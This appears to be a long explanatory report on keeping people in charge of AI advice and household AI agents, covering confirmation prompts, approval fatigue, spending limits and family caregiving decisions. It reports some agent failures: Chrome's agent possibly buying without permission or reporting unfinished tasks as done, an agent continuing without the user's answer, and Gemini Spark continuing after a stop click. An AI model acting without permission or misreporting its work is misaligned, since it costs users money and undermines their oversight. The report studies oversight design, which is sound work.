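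People can reject wrong advice without becoming suspicious of all advice if they know something the AI doesn't or can check its answer. Someone comparing two faces can look again. A parent whose child takes a medicine that weakens the immune system can reject advice that ignores this fact. But a 30-second wait doesn't help a lay user judge whether two medicines are safe together, unless they spend it reading the leaflet.

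As AI systems improve, people also have to be better at telling wrong advice from right for a pause to improve accuracy. If the AI in the example were right 98% of the time, the person would have to reject wrong advice about 33 times as often as right advice. General pauses will therefore become harder to justify on accuracy alone, but questions about facts that only the person knows may remain useful.

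This calculation counts all mistakes equally, although some are worse than others when a child is sick. It makes sense to have the parent stop and check the child before accepting advice that the child can stay at home, but a chatbot shouldn't delay advice to call an ambulance by even 10 seconds.

The content of the step matters too. Asking "Are you sure?" adds nothing to what the parent knows, but asking "Is he as alert as he usually is when he has a temperature?" makes the parent look at the child and compare him with how he was during earlier fevers, which the chatbot can't do.

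### Letting people correct what the AI has assumed

People can also contribute what they know by changing the assumptions behind the advice. Schott, Hienert and Kern (2026), in *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?*, watched seven people in Britain look for a laptop with a chatbot's help. The chatbot worked out requirements from what people said, ranked the laptops and offered to explain the ranking. If someone wanted to play modern games, for example, it told them it had assumed they needed a separate graphics processor.

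Participants found the chatbot easy to use, and six of the seven said they would use or try one like it. The most serious problem was the explanation of the ranking, which gave each laptop a "penalty" for every requirement it failed to meet. Four people found these explanations hard to interpret. One asked, "why is the price penalty given as 34%?" and was also confused when a laptop dropped in the ranking because of a storage requirement they had never mentioned.

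Four participants wanted more control over the search or more tailored answers. One asked for simple filters like those on Amazon, and another wanted to sort the laptops by price. Two worried that a real shop's chatbot might steer them towards more expensive models. Sorting by price would let a buyer see whether the chatbot had left out cheaper ones, if the list included every suitable laptop.

Schott and colleagues propose that the chatbot show the requirements it has inferred, so that people can confirm or correct them, and add sliders that update the results immediately. They haven't tested these changes. Their study looked for faults in a single product and had no comparison group, so it shows what some users asked for but not whether the controls would lead to better choices.

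The proposal does fit the condition for an extra step to pay, because people usually know their own requirements better than the AI does. The chatbot that advised the couple to repay their loan could show two assumptions above its answer:

> I have assumed that you have other savings for emergencies and that your lender doesn't charge for early repayment. You can change either assumption if it is wrong.

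The couple can correct the assumption about their savings immediately and look up the other one in the loan agreement. If the list also gave the interest rates, the length of the loan and eight other details, they would probably skip it. So the list should contain only the assumptions that would change the advice if they were wrong. The AI has to choose these, and it can still leave out one that matters.

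## What keeps the person in charge when the AI can act?

If the couple with the loan gave an AI agent access to their bank account, it could repay the loan for them. A wrong assumption about their savings would then cost them money, perhaps before they had read the assumption. Nothing happens on an AI's advice until the person acts, but an agent can act while the person is asleep, so its designers have to decide when it must stop and wait for the person.

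Agents that do household errands are already on sale. In July, OpenAI (2026) introduced ChatGPT Work, which can use websites to compare energy plans or prepare a booking. Google's Gemini Spark can manage a calendar and reply to emails, and Amazon's shopping assistant can order a product when its price falls.

### From listing options to acting alone

In 1978, the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation, ranging from the person doing everything to the computer acting without any input from the person. The middle levels are the most useful for thinking about household agents. Suppose a family is going away for a weekend in January and has a system that can control the heating.

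| Level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 2 | Lists all the heating schedules the family could use |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one, such as 12°C until Sunday evening |
| 5 | Sets it if someone approves |
| 6 | Sets it in 30 minutes unless someone objects |
| 7 | Sets it and tells the family afterwards |

At level 1, the family gets no help. At level 8, the system acts and tells them only if they ask, and at level 9 it tells them only if it decides to. At level 10, it acts without regard to them.

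The biggest change for the family comes between levels 5 and 6, because at level 6 silence counts as consent. If the grandmother has decided to stay at home and nobody reads the message, the house stays warm at level 5 but goes cold at level 6. The distinction can be less clear in real products. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* records that an earlier OpenAI agent could sometimes continue if the user didn't answer its question.

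*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each part can be automated to a different level. A smart lock, for example, could detect and identify a visitor by itself but leave a person to decide whether to open the door. That would be sensible even in a home where the heating is fully automatic, because a family may never recover what a burglar takes, whereas a cold house warms up in a few hours.

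Parasuraman and his co-authors also point out that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. Someone who used to set the thermostat now has to read messages about it and notice when one is wrong. Bainbridge thought people were bad at this kind of supervising.

### What current agents ask before they buy

OpenAI's and Google's instructions differ a good deal on purchases. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT should ask before it makes a payment, confirms a booking or does anything else that is hard to reverse or creates a financial, legal or account commitment. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps* lists purchases among the actions that need confirmation, along with sending messages, changing the user's data and submitting web forms. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you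 with auto browse*, the agent in Chrome may instead have users finish the payment themselves.

Anthropic has published two different rules on purchases for Claude in Chrome, its browser agent. The *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists purchases among the things Claude may never do, while *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* says Claude asks first. Someone who read only one of these pages couldn't be sure what the agent would do.

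Amazon alone has several ways for customers to approve a purchase. When a customer orders by voice, Amazon has its assistant Alexa state the total price and ask for confirmation. Before Buy for Me places an order on another shop's website, the customer confirms the address, costs and payment method on an Amazon checkout page. Alexa for Shopping, which Amazon launched in 2026, can fill a basket on a schedule and leave the customer to review it and pay.

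Auto Buy goes furthest, reaching level 7 with a chance to undo. Modern Retail's *Amazon’s shopping bot Rufus can now automatically buy products for you* describes how the customer names a price and ticks a box. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon Rufus price alerts*, that request can stay active for six months. When the price falls far enough, Amazon places the order, charges the default card and tells the customer, who then has 24 hours to cancel.

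An agent that is supposed to ask before it acts may not always do so. 9to5Google reports that Chrome's agent checks a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks, before it opens a page, but only "will try to" pause before a payment or a message. The list works the same way every time for the sites on it, while the pause depends on the agent recognising that an action matters. Google warns that the agent might buy something without permission, and holds the user responsible if it does.

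### Controls before the agent acts

A confirmation step protects people from an agent that has misunderstood them, as long as the step appears at the right moment. A button marked "Start free trial" may commit someone to £12 a month from June, and an agent might not treat it as a purchase. Futurism quoted one user of Operator, an OpenAI agent from 2025, who was annoyed that it hadn't asked for help when it clearly needed to. Other users, according to Futurism's *Double Agent*, found that it kept asking them about tasks it should have managed alone.

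People also need to know what they are approving. They can notice a commitment they didn't want if the prompt is "Pay £12 a month from 1 June until you cancel" rather than "Submit this form?" Chrome's agent shows its plan before it starts, so that the user can check whether it has understood the request. But a plan written before the agent visits the website can't include a fee that appears only at the checkout, so the preview of a payment should use the figures on the final page.

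Spending limits reduce the damage from mistakes that nobody notices. With a limit of £40 an order and one order a month, an agent can waste at most £480 a year. Without the monthly limit, it could waste £400 in an afternoon by ordering ten times. These limits work only if the agent obeys them, and The Decoder reports only that Chrome's agent "is supposed to respect" a budget. Even an enforced limit doesn't prevent cheap mistakes with serious results, such as buying the wrong medicine for £5.

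Permissions that expire protect people from their own outdated decisions. Suppose expectant parents set Auto Buy for a pushchair in March and a neighbour gives them one in May. In August the price drops and Amazon orders a second pushchair. Amazon's own example of a scheduled purchase partly deals with this problem by adding sunscreen to the basket only if the customer hasn't bought any in the last two months, but Amazon presumably wouldn't know about a bottle from the local chemist.

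When someone signs in to a website through ChatGPT's cloud browser for one task, the session remains available for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it. Shorter permissions would reduce the risk of leaving that access open, but users would see more prompts.

### Controls after it has started

Delay and undo help people who notice a mistake late. Auto Buy's 24-hour window only helps customers who read the notice that day, so someone on a long flight would miss it. Delay can also do harm, for example if the family's heating system waits for an answer while the pipes freeze.

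Undoing an AI's action may take more work than it sounds. To reverse something Gemini Spark has done in Google's calendar or email, the user follows a link and makes the change by hand. This is easy for one appointment but could take an evening for 200 emails. The user also can't undo the effect of a message that someone has already read.

An activity log lets people see what the AI did and fix mistakes afterwards, but it doesn't prevent them, and many people will probably never open it. Gemini Spark, for example, shows the steps it has completed and the files it has read or changed. A log can also be wrong. Google warns that its Chrome agent may report a task as done when it isn't, so an order number from the shop is better evidence of a purchase than the agent's report.

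A stop button may stop less than the user expects. If someone clicks "Stop" in Chrome's side panel while Gemini Spark is browsing, the browsing ends, but Spark may continue the task with another tool or a browser on a remote computer. A different stop button, in Spark's own text box, cancels the whole task. A frightened user is unlikely to know this. One button should end everything and then show what the agent has already done. Even that button wouldn't help with tasks that run while the user is offline, which is why Google advises against scheduling sensitive tasks.

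### Why repeated prompts lose their force

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Cookie notices encourage the same habit because they appear on one website after another, the quickest button dismisses them, and nothing bad seems to follow. Someone who has approved 40 harmless requests from an agent has likewise learned to click "Allow" to get the job finished.

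The most detailed figures come from programmers who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, not from households. Users approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if 99% were harmless.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, each tester saw one permission request for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the request came early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more requests. Some of this drop may be because the group that reached 50 requests included more people who clicked through quickly.

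Anthropic's auto mode, an automated check, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

Anthropic sells the product that did well in this test. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a bad command. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the check blocked, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The results still suggest that a long series of similar requests is poor protection.

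Many users also turn the requests off. By June 2026, 62% had either used a mode that skips them or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. Asking users about every action can therefore lead them to turn off the requests entirely.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of its requests to carry out a single action. Some of those rejections surely come from people who want something done another way, rather than from people who caught a dangerous mistake. But the rejections suggest that people read the plans and compare them with what they wanted.

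### More confirmation or better-chosen confirmation?

Google calls active supervision the most important protection for people who use its agents. The argument for frequent confirmation is that an agent can't always tell which actions matter, so any action it takes without asking might be harmful. By contrast, Anthropic announced in October 2026 that an automated check would replace most approval requests by default in most of its apps for individuals and small teams.

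A rough calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose that an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 20 would be harmful. If it asks about all of them and the person catches 5% of the harmful ones, as Anthropic's testers did late in a session, the person stops 1. If it asks about only 50 actions, including 15 of the harmful ones, and the person catches 17%, they stop about 2.6. Asking less often works better as long as the agent's selection includes more than this share of the harmful actions:

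0.05 / 0.17 ≈ 29%

An agent that chooses reasonably well should manage that, if fewer requests do keep people as alert as the testers were at the start. But at least 17 of the 20 harmful actions go ahead under either policy, so changing the number of requests isn't enough. The requests also have to work better, and something else has to catch the mistakes people miss.

An automated check can catch actions that look dangerous to an outsider. Anthropic compared real coding sessions that its safety system had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode, which uses an automated check. But users chose their own mode, and may have chosen different modes for different kinds of work.

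The check is less suited to errands that depend on what a family knows. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, the check compares each action with the user's original request. If that request is out of date, an action can match it and still be wrong, as in the pushchair example, where the parents did ask for one.

The case for fewer, better-chosen requests is therefore strong for mistakes that software can recognise, but the agent still has to ask about those that only the person can recognise. Anthropic partly agrees. In its permissions guide, it advises people to stay close, or return to manual approval, when an agent handles money, important files or messages in their name. Users then have to anticipate the risky moment themselves, which is hard if they handed over the errand to avoid thinking about it.

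### Reordering a father's tablets

Suppose a man in his seventies takes amlodipine, a blood pressure medicine, and has asked his daughter to handle his orders. She connects an AI agent to his pharmacy account. The agent should ask before taking a step if a mistake could do real harm, if the family couldn't undo it in time, or if it has reason to doubt what they want.

| Step | Harm if it is wrong | Can the family undo it? | What the agent should do |
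|---|---|---|---|
| Work out when the tablets will run out | Small | Yes | Act and record it |
| Put last month's items in the basket | None until it orders them | Yes | Act, then show them in the preview |
| Send the order and pay for delivery | Wrong tablets or none | Only until dispatch | Ask once, with a preview |
| Change the strength, dose or product | Possibly serious | Not after he has taken one | Leave it to the daughter and the pharmacist |
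| Use a new delivery address | Several days without tablets | Hardly, after dispatch | Ask separately |
| Tell the father when to expect the delivery | Small | Yes, with a correction | Act and record it |

In a month when the medicine and address stay the same, the daughter would get one request, compared with four from an agent that asked at every step. Most current agents would also ask before messaging her father. That seems unnecessary here, because she can approve the wording once and a wrong delivery day does little harm.

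The daughter could set a limit of one order a month and £10 for delivery, and let the permission lapse after six months unless she renews it. These limits would stop repeated or expensive orders. They wouldn't stop the agent from ordering tablets that her father no longer takes, so the request for approval has to deal with that:

> I'm ready to order 28 tablets of your father's amlodipine (5 mg, one a day). They would arrive at his flat by Thursday, and delivery costs £4. I can't see whether his doctor has changed or stopped it since the last order. Has anything changed, and how many tablets does he have left?

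The agent should send this request when he has about ten days' supply left. If he doesn't answer, he comes to no immediate harm, and the agent has time to remind him. If the agent waited until the last day and he didn't answer, it would have to either order without approval or let him run out.

The question about changes matters because the family may know something the pharmacy doesn't. For example, the father may have stopped the tablets himself because his ankles were swelling, which amlodipine can cause. But the daughter could get used to answering "no" every month, just as the programmers got used to approving commands.

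The question about how many tablets are left is harder to answer out of habit, because someone has to look in the packet. The message leaves out the number the agent expects, since the daughter might just agree with it. If her father has 20 tablets left instead of 10, he has probably missed about ten days, and she should talk to him and the pharmacist before the agent orders more.

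## What changes when the decision concerns a child, an ageing parent or a household?

In families, the person who asks an AI system is often not the person its advice affects. If a daughter approves an order for her father's amlodipine and the dose is wrong, he is the one who feels dizzy, and he may never have seen the request. Several people may have to live with the result, but usually only the account holder sees the questions, the answers and the requests for approval.

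When a decision concerns someone other than the user, a design can protect the user's final say and leave the affected person with none. Who should have the final say depends on the person and the decision. A two-year-old can't weigh a night at home against a trip to the hospital, so his parent has to decide for him. A fifteen-year-old can make many decisions himself, and an ageing father can decide whether to take his tablets as long as he understands what they are for.

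### Parents deciding for a child

Parents seem to use AI for health questions more than other adults. Merck Manuals' *More Than 3 in 5 Americans Use AI Tools for Medical Information* (2026) reports a Harris Poll of 2,057 American adults, in which 83% of those with children under 18 used AI for medical information, compared with 52% of the rest. Age may explain much of the gap, because 77% of Millennials and of Generation Z used it, whether or not they had children.

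*The critical need for expert oversight of ChatGPT* (Leslie-Miller, Simon and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 116 parents, run soon after ChatGPT appeared. The parents read texts on subjects such as infant sleep and nutrition. Experts had written some of them, and ChatGPT had written the others under an expert's supervision. Parents saw little difference between the two in trustworthiness, expertise or accuracy. Where they did see one, they rated ChatGPT's text as more trustworthy and accurate and said they would be more likely to rely on it. The widely repeated claim that parents trust AI more than doctors comes from this experiment.

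Lynch (2024) explains in the university's press release, *ChatGPT needs expert supervision to help parents with children's health care information*, that the parents didn't know who had written each text. They were judging only the text, so their ratings can't show whom they trust. The release nevertheless says that parents trust AI more than health professionals "when the author is unknown". Vice's headline, *Parents Trust ChatGPT More Than Doctors, New Study Finds*, omits that condition. Fox News did report, further down in its article, that there was "little distinction" between ChatGPT and the experts.

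The preference may reverse when people know who is advising them. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* describes experiments in which people said they were less likely to follow a chatbot's advice than a doctor's. Those results are also based mostly on what people said they would do. The parents' ratings are still worrying because some early ChatGPT drafts contained errors, and a parent at home has no expert to check the text. A text can seem accurate when it isn't, which is also a problem with the caregivers' ratings of GPT-4o's answers.

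*AI and Parenting*, an April 2026 survey of 1,004 American parents by the children's hospital Lurie Children's, found that 31% said they had followed AI advice over their own instincts. About 9% of all the parents, or 30% of that group, had done so on a health matter. Half of the parents said they always double-checked AI advice on parenting, and 9% said they never did. The hospital doesn't say how it chose the parents, and the survey can't show whether the AI or the instinct was right. Following the AI may be the better choice when, for example, a parent's instinct is to wait and the AI's advice is to call a doctor.

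Savaş, Tümkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Primiparous Mothers Using ChatGPT for Breastfeeding and Infant Care*, interviewed 15 first-time mothers in Istanbul who had used ChatGPT. They used it at night, or when they didn't want to bother a doctor again. One sent voice messages because she had no time to type at night. Another trusted it more than the people around her, the youngest of whom had last cared for a baby thirty years earlier.

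The mothers said they avoided ChatGPT when a baby's illness was serious or complicated. That limit seems sensible, but it depends on the mother recognising that the illness is serious. Participants in the experiment with medical scenarios tended to underestimate urgency, and a baby can't say that it feels worse than yesterday.

A chatbot with access to the child's medical records could fill in some of what a parent leaves out. Hunter, Thammasitboon and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility of a Large Language Model Chatbot to Support Parental Understanding*, gave 14 parents of children in intensive care ten minutes each with a GPT-4o chatbot that had information from the child's records. The study had no comparison group and was meant to prepare for a proper trial. The parents also had doctors and nurses nearby, so the chatbot was meant to help them understand the care rather than replace it.

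### Teenagers who ask for themselves

As children grow up, they start to ask AI systems directly, often without their parents' knowledge. For *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), McClain, Anderson and colleagues surveyed 1,458 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 and one parent of each. Sixty-four percent of the teenagers said they used chatbots, but only 51% of parents thought their teenager did, and 28% weren't sure. Twelve percent of the teenagers had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice. Only 18% of parents were comfortable with that, and 58% were not.

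Many of these conversations remain secret. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. They found that 19.2% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and that 63.3% of these had told nobody. That means that about one in eight of all the young people had asked for such advice and kept it to themselves:

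0.192 × 0.633 ≈ 12%

Earlier in 2025, a survey by some of the same researchers found that about one in eight respondents asked for advice (Brown University School of Public Health, *One in eight adolescents and young adults use AI chatbots*, 2025). Use has probably grown, though the two surveys may have worded the question differently.

These young people were more likely to have asked a chatbot about their mental health if they had also recently talked to a doctor about it, so chatbots haven't simply replaced doctors for them. Of those who asked a chatbot, 91.7% found the advice at least somewhat helpful, but a rating by someone who told nobody reflects only that person's own judgement.

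Teenagers describe less trust in health AI than those figures might suggest. In *From Efficiency to Meaning* (2026), adolescents showed considerable trust in it, but many wanted a human involved. They also said they would trust an AI more if it gave its sources, because they took this as a sign that its makers had built it on sound information. Links posed the same risk for adults, who found answers with sources more credible even when they hadn't opened them.

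Parents who read full transcripts of their child's chatbot conversations may start an argument about why the child asked a question, and overlook bad advice in the answer. In *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (2026), many parents reacted more strongly to what a question revealed about the child than to anything in the chatbot's reply, and a few took certain questions as a sign that the child depended too much on the chatbot. After such an argument, the child may stop asking, or use a chatbot that the parent doesn't know about.

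It makes sense to protect a teenager's say over ordinary questions and a parent's ability to step in when there is serious danger. A chatbot could tell a fifteen-year-old in advance what it will report to her parents, such as a plan to hurt herself, and otherwise encourage her to talk to an adult she trusts. But a parent who sees only reports of danger can't correct ordinary bad advice, for example about a diet. This problem is much more serious for a nine-year-old, so shared use would suit a child of that age better than private conversations.

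### Who hears about an older person's mistakes

Unlike a young child, an ageing parent has often made their own decisions for fifty years before a device starts reporting on them to their adult children. In *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent*, Chang, Reig and colleagues (2025) showed illustrated stories about such devices to 16 older Americans who considered themselves healthy, and to nine people with memory problems, each joined by a relative who cared for them.

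In one story, a man with a history of wandering off walks to his front door while his wife is out. The agent locks the door and messages her. In another, a woman tells her son that stopping at a green light was a one-time mistake, and the agent mentions two more driving errors she made that week. The agent may be right both times, but it has prevented the man from leaving and sided with the son in an argument.

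People with memory problems were more willing to accept such help than healthy people. One 69-year-old man said that if he often made mistakes with money, "my children need to know". Many healthy participants feared that accepting an agent would make them more likely to develop dementia, and some were sure they would never need one. Yet they expected a future agent to know their habits well. The people best able to set the rules for an agent may therefore be the least willing to do so, and may find the rules harder to understand by the time they want its help.

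The man could turn his remark into a rule. For example, the agent would tell only him about one unpaid bill, but would tell his daughter if three bills went unpaid within two months. He would know what the agent would tell her and when, and he could change the threshold of three while he is still able to judge it.

False alarms also affect who should be alerted first. A man of 72 told Chang and colleagues that he wore a fall detector in bed, and that his family called him whenever he knocked it by mistake. If someone falls twice a year and knocks the detector once a week, only 2 of the year's 54 alerts are real, or about 4%, and the family may come to ignore them. If the device first buzzes and gives the wearer a minute to cancel, most false alarms need not reach the family. Although it was risky to treat silence as consent in the heating example, silence should trigger the call here, because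 someone who is unconscious can't press a button.

The following arrangement might suit a man in the early stage of dementia who lives with his wife and has agreed to it.

| What happens | What he hears first | When someone else hears | What he can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector registers a fall | A buzz, with a minute to cancel | If he doesn't answer | Cancel the call |
| He misses a tablet | A reminder | If he misses two days in a row | Refuse the tablet |
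| He makes an unusual payment | A question about what it is for | If there are several in a month | Make the payment |
| He opens the front door at night | A question about where he is going | At once, if he has been lost before | Go out |

The person told about the payments shouldn't be the one who receives them. In one of the stories, a woman had been giving her niece unusually large sums. If the niece had set up the account, an agent that reported to the account holder would have warned the niece. The last row may also have to change as the illness gets worse, especially if the house is on a busy road.

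### Supported and substituted decisions

In supported decision-making, other people help someone understand the options and express a choice, but that person still decides. In substituted decision-making, someone else decides for them, ideally based on what they would have wanted. The difference is clearest when the person and the helper disagree, because the person's choice stands only in supported decision-making.

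An interface meant to help someone make a decision can end up handing it to someone else, even if nobody intended that. In *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how 45 people with cognitive impairment used health apps and chatbots. One man with mild impairment said that an app had told him to show its advice to his daughter and not to decide by himself. She read it and told him what to do. Another tried to change the time of a reminder, but the system first required a second person's face. A woman got a message telling her to leave a matter to her family, and she stopped, although she didn't fully understand why.

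Other systems helped people decide or act for themselves. When a man couldn't find his medicine, the AI asked whether he had opened a certain drawer the day before, and he gradually remembered. A woman said her app always asked whether and when she had eaten that day, and gave her time to think before it answered. This kind of help takes longer and can tire people, but it doesn't require anyone else's permission.

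Meng and colleagues conclude that protective features help people with severe impairment but can restrict those with mild impairment. The evidence for the restriction is stronger. Almost everyone with mild impairment described some conflict between safety and independence, but none of the 11 people with severe impairment spoke for themselves. Their use of the systems was described by relatives and, in equal number, by doctors, who tend to value oversight. Meng and colleagues point out that the conflict may persist but become harder to see as people lose the ability to object.

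Companion chatbots raise the same problem in a milder form. One woman said she sometimes didn't want to stop talking to hers because it felt like company. Another user liked chatting with AI. His doctor had moved him to a chatbot that ends long conversations, and he joked that it pushed him away. Doctors worried that AI would weaken already fragile relationships. That worry may be a good reason to suggest calling a friend, but an adult with mild impairment can reasonably choose to talk to a machine for an hour. Disability researchers use "dignity of risk" to mean that people with cognitive disabilities should be able to make choices and take reasonable risks.

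A dementia diagnosis alone doesn't settle who should decide. *Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care* (2026), which proposes a design for care agents, treats a person's capacity as specific to one decision at one time, and has the agent seek the person's current choice whenever possible. Someone may be able to say whether she wants help with washing but not to compare two care contracts, and may manage better in the morning than in the evening. A system with only one setting for "has dementia" can't adapt to these differences. Offering few choices, using the same wording each time and allowing enough time to answer can matter more than fluent conversation.

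Consent given early also becomes less reliable with time. Suppose the man with the payment rule now says he doesn't want his daughter to hear about his bills. He understood the risk better when he agreed to the rule, but he is the one who has to live with the reports now. If the bills are small, the agent should probably respect his refusal. If he is about to lose his home, someone may have to overrule him, and that should be a person who can explain the decision to him and answer for it, rather than a forgotten setting.

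Many designs also assume that a relative is always available. *Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care* argues that this excludes people who live alone, don't get on with their families or have overworked carers. If no relative answers, the task should go to a named professional service, so that the agent doesn't drop it or start making more serious decisions by itself.

### One account and several residents

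An agent that asks before it turns down the heating protects the person who gets the message, but not necessarily everyone else in the household. If a family goes away for a January weekend while the grandmother stays at home, her son might approve 12°C from his hotel. She would then get cold even though a person had confirmed the action.

According to *KRATOS* (2019), which proposes a system for sharing control of smart homes, most smart home platforms gave each user either full control or none. Some locks offered temporary guest access, but such solutions worked only for particular devices. Platforms may have improved since then, but an AI agent connected through one person's account can recreate the problem by taking instructions only from that person.

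The imbalance between household members starts when one person chooses and installs the devices. *Security and Privacy Perspectives of People Living in Shared Home Environments* (2024) reviews research on the other people who live or work in these homes, including nannies, whose privacy choices depend partly on their employers' power over them. A shared speaker can also reveal one resident's questions to another, and someone who asks it about a lump or a divorce may not know who can read the history.

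Giving each member of a household a fixed role, such as "administrator" or "guest", solves only part of the problem. *On the Principle of Accountability* (2020) cites research in which people's decisions about access depended on more than the type of file and who wanted to see it, and reports a concern that smart homes impose formal roles on families. A sixteen-year-old may need no control over the heating in an ordinary week but full control when home alone. The paper also argues that whoever manages the devices owes the rest of the family an explanation of what happens to their data. A first step would be a screen that any resident can open to see what the house records and who has access to it.

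Joint approval goes further and requires several people to agree before the system acts. It can be slow. If four residents each have an 80% chance of answering within a day, independently of one another, the chance that all four answer in time is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 41%

A household that required everyone's approval for everything would often do nothing, even when everyone agreed. It makes more sense to ask only the people who are affected by an action and can't easily avoid it. One person in a cold house should be able to turn up the heating, and one person's refusal should be enough to keep a camera out of a shared room. If someone doesn't answer, the heating should stay on and the camera should stay off.

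Joint approval also works only if everyone can safely refuse. A woman whose partner installed the locks and reads the smart speaker's history may press "Approve" because he is standing next to her. She needs to be able to find out who can track her, and cut off that access, without the system notifying him. But he could use a control that sends no notification to lock her out of the house. A safer design would let each resident privately withdraw access to their own location and messages, but would not let anyone acting alone remove another resident's access to the doors or heating.

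### Three siblings and their mother's care

Suppose that Joan, who is 81 and has early dementia, fell in her kitchen in August. Her daughter Carol lives ten minutes away and looks after her. Her son Neil lives two hours away, and her other son, Peter, lives abroad. Neil uploads a social worker's assessment and some family emails to a chatbot and asks how they can afford to keep their mother at home. He sends the others this summary:

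> Home care is the best option. It would cost about £392 a week for 14 hours of visits, with family support, compared with £1,250 for a care home. Joan could stay in familiar surroundings.

*Empathy by Design* (2025) observes that family carers often become the main interpreters of medical information for someone else. Here, Neil's chatbot interprets it for the whole family. Its summary answers Neil's question, which assumed that Joan would stay at home. Peter and Carol can't see that question, so they may take the summary for a neutral comparison, although it reflects only what Neil asked and uploaded.

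The phrase "with family support" also doesn't show that Carol would give 20 hours a week of her time. At the £28 an hour the paid carers charge, those hours would cost £560, bringing home care to £952 a week. It would then be £298 a week cheaper than the care home, instead of £858. Carol may be glad to do the work, but she should be the one to offer it.

Nobody has asked Joan, who has been afraid of being alone at night since the fall. The documents don't mention this fear, and the 14 hours of visits are all in the daytime, so the plan doesn't address what troubles her most. The siblings might have assumed that she wanted to stay at home no matter what.

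Each of the four needs to see something different, in addition to Neil's question, the list of documents he uploaded and the date.

| Person | What they need to see | What only they can add |
|---|---|---|
| Joan | Two options, in familiar words, and what each would change in her day | What she fears and what she would miss |
| Carol | The hours the plan expects from her, and who comes if she is ill | How much she can and wants to do |
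| Neil | The full cost, including unpaid work, and the options his question left out | What he can pay, and for how long |
| Peter | The social worker's assessment itself, not only the summary | What he can do from abroad |

The siblings should each write down their own views before they read the chatbot's summary. If all three read it first and then agree, they have accepted the chatbot's opinion rather than reached the same view independently. Peter is the least able to check the summary because he sees his mother least often.

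Someone should talk to Joan before the siblings settle on a plan, preferably without all three of them in the room. The social worker might be better placed than Neil, because Joan may not want to disappoint her son. The chatbot could help to prepare the words:

> You fell in August, and we want you to be safe. You could stay here, and a carer would come every morning and evening. Or you could live at Elm Court, where someone is awake all night. You don't have to choose today. What worries you most?

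If Joan is confused that day, the social worker can ask again on another morning in the same words. If she can't follow the choice at all, her children may have to make it for her. They would need a record of what she has said about it, with dates and the name of whoever heard it, kept separate from their own wishes. For example, "She told Carol on 3 September that the nights frighten her" is evidence of what Joan wants, while "She would be happier in a home" may only be Neil's opinion.

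Joan's answer adds options the summary didn't contain, such as a carer who sleeps in the flat or a two-week stay at Elm Court. If she disliked Elm Court, she could come home after the two weeks, but only if the family had kept her flat. They should therefore ask her about the flat separately and not treat her agreement to the stay as agreement to move.

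## How should an AI advise when the answer depends on a person's values?

Joan's children can look up what Elm Court costs, but not how much she values waking up in her own flat. People bring many questions like this to AI systems, such as whether to leave a partner or choose a milder treatment. Even an AI that knew every relevant fact couldn't answer them without knowing or assuming what the person cares about.

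### Why accuracy is the wrong measure

Suppose that a woman with a long-term illness can take a strong drug or a mild one. In this invented example, 10 of every 100 people on the strong drug relapse within a year and 45 feel tired most days. On the mild drug, 30 relapse and 5 feel tired. The strong drug therefore prevents 20 relapses per 100 people but makes 40 more of them tired. If nothing else differs, it suits her better when

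0.20 × harm of a relapse > 0.40 × harm of a year's tiredness

She should take the strong drug if a relapse would be more than twice as bad for her as a year of tiredness. A doctor can check the AI's figures of 20 and 40, but only she can judge whether a relapse would be that much worse. A retired woman who lives alone might dread a relapse more, while a mother of small children might dread the tiredness more, so they could both choose well by choosing different drugs. An AI that recommended the strong drug to both would give one of them bad advice, even if its facts were correct.

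Researchers therefore need other ways to judge such decisions. They can test whether the woman knows her options and the likely outcomes, compare her choice with what she says matters to her, or ask her months later whether she regrets it.

All of these measures can mislead. Of 100 women who take the strong drug for good reasons, 10 will still relapse, and some of them may regret a sensible choice. A woman who never heard of the mild drug may regret nothing, because she doesn't know she had another option. If an AI has talked a woman into fearing a relapse more than she used to, her choice will fit her stated values perfectly, but the AI will have changed those values. Knowledge is the easiest to test, but a woman can know all the figures and still choose what her husband wants instead of what she wants.

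### Decision aids

Medicine has a well-tested tool for such choices, the decision aid. It sets out the options, their likely outcomes and the values at stake without recommending an option. The review *Decision aids to help older people make health decisions* (2016) uses a definition from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. That definition requires an aid to make the decision explicit and to give at least the options, including carrying on as before, and their outcomes. The review also covers aids for relatives deciding for someone else.

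Many aids add a values exercise. For example, the woman might rate how much she would mind a relapse and how much she would mind being tired, then see which drug fits her ratings. Under the International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS), a set of quality criteria, makers of an aid should also describe the good and bad features of each option in equal detail and disclose who paid for the aid.

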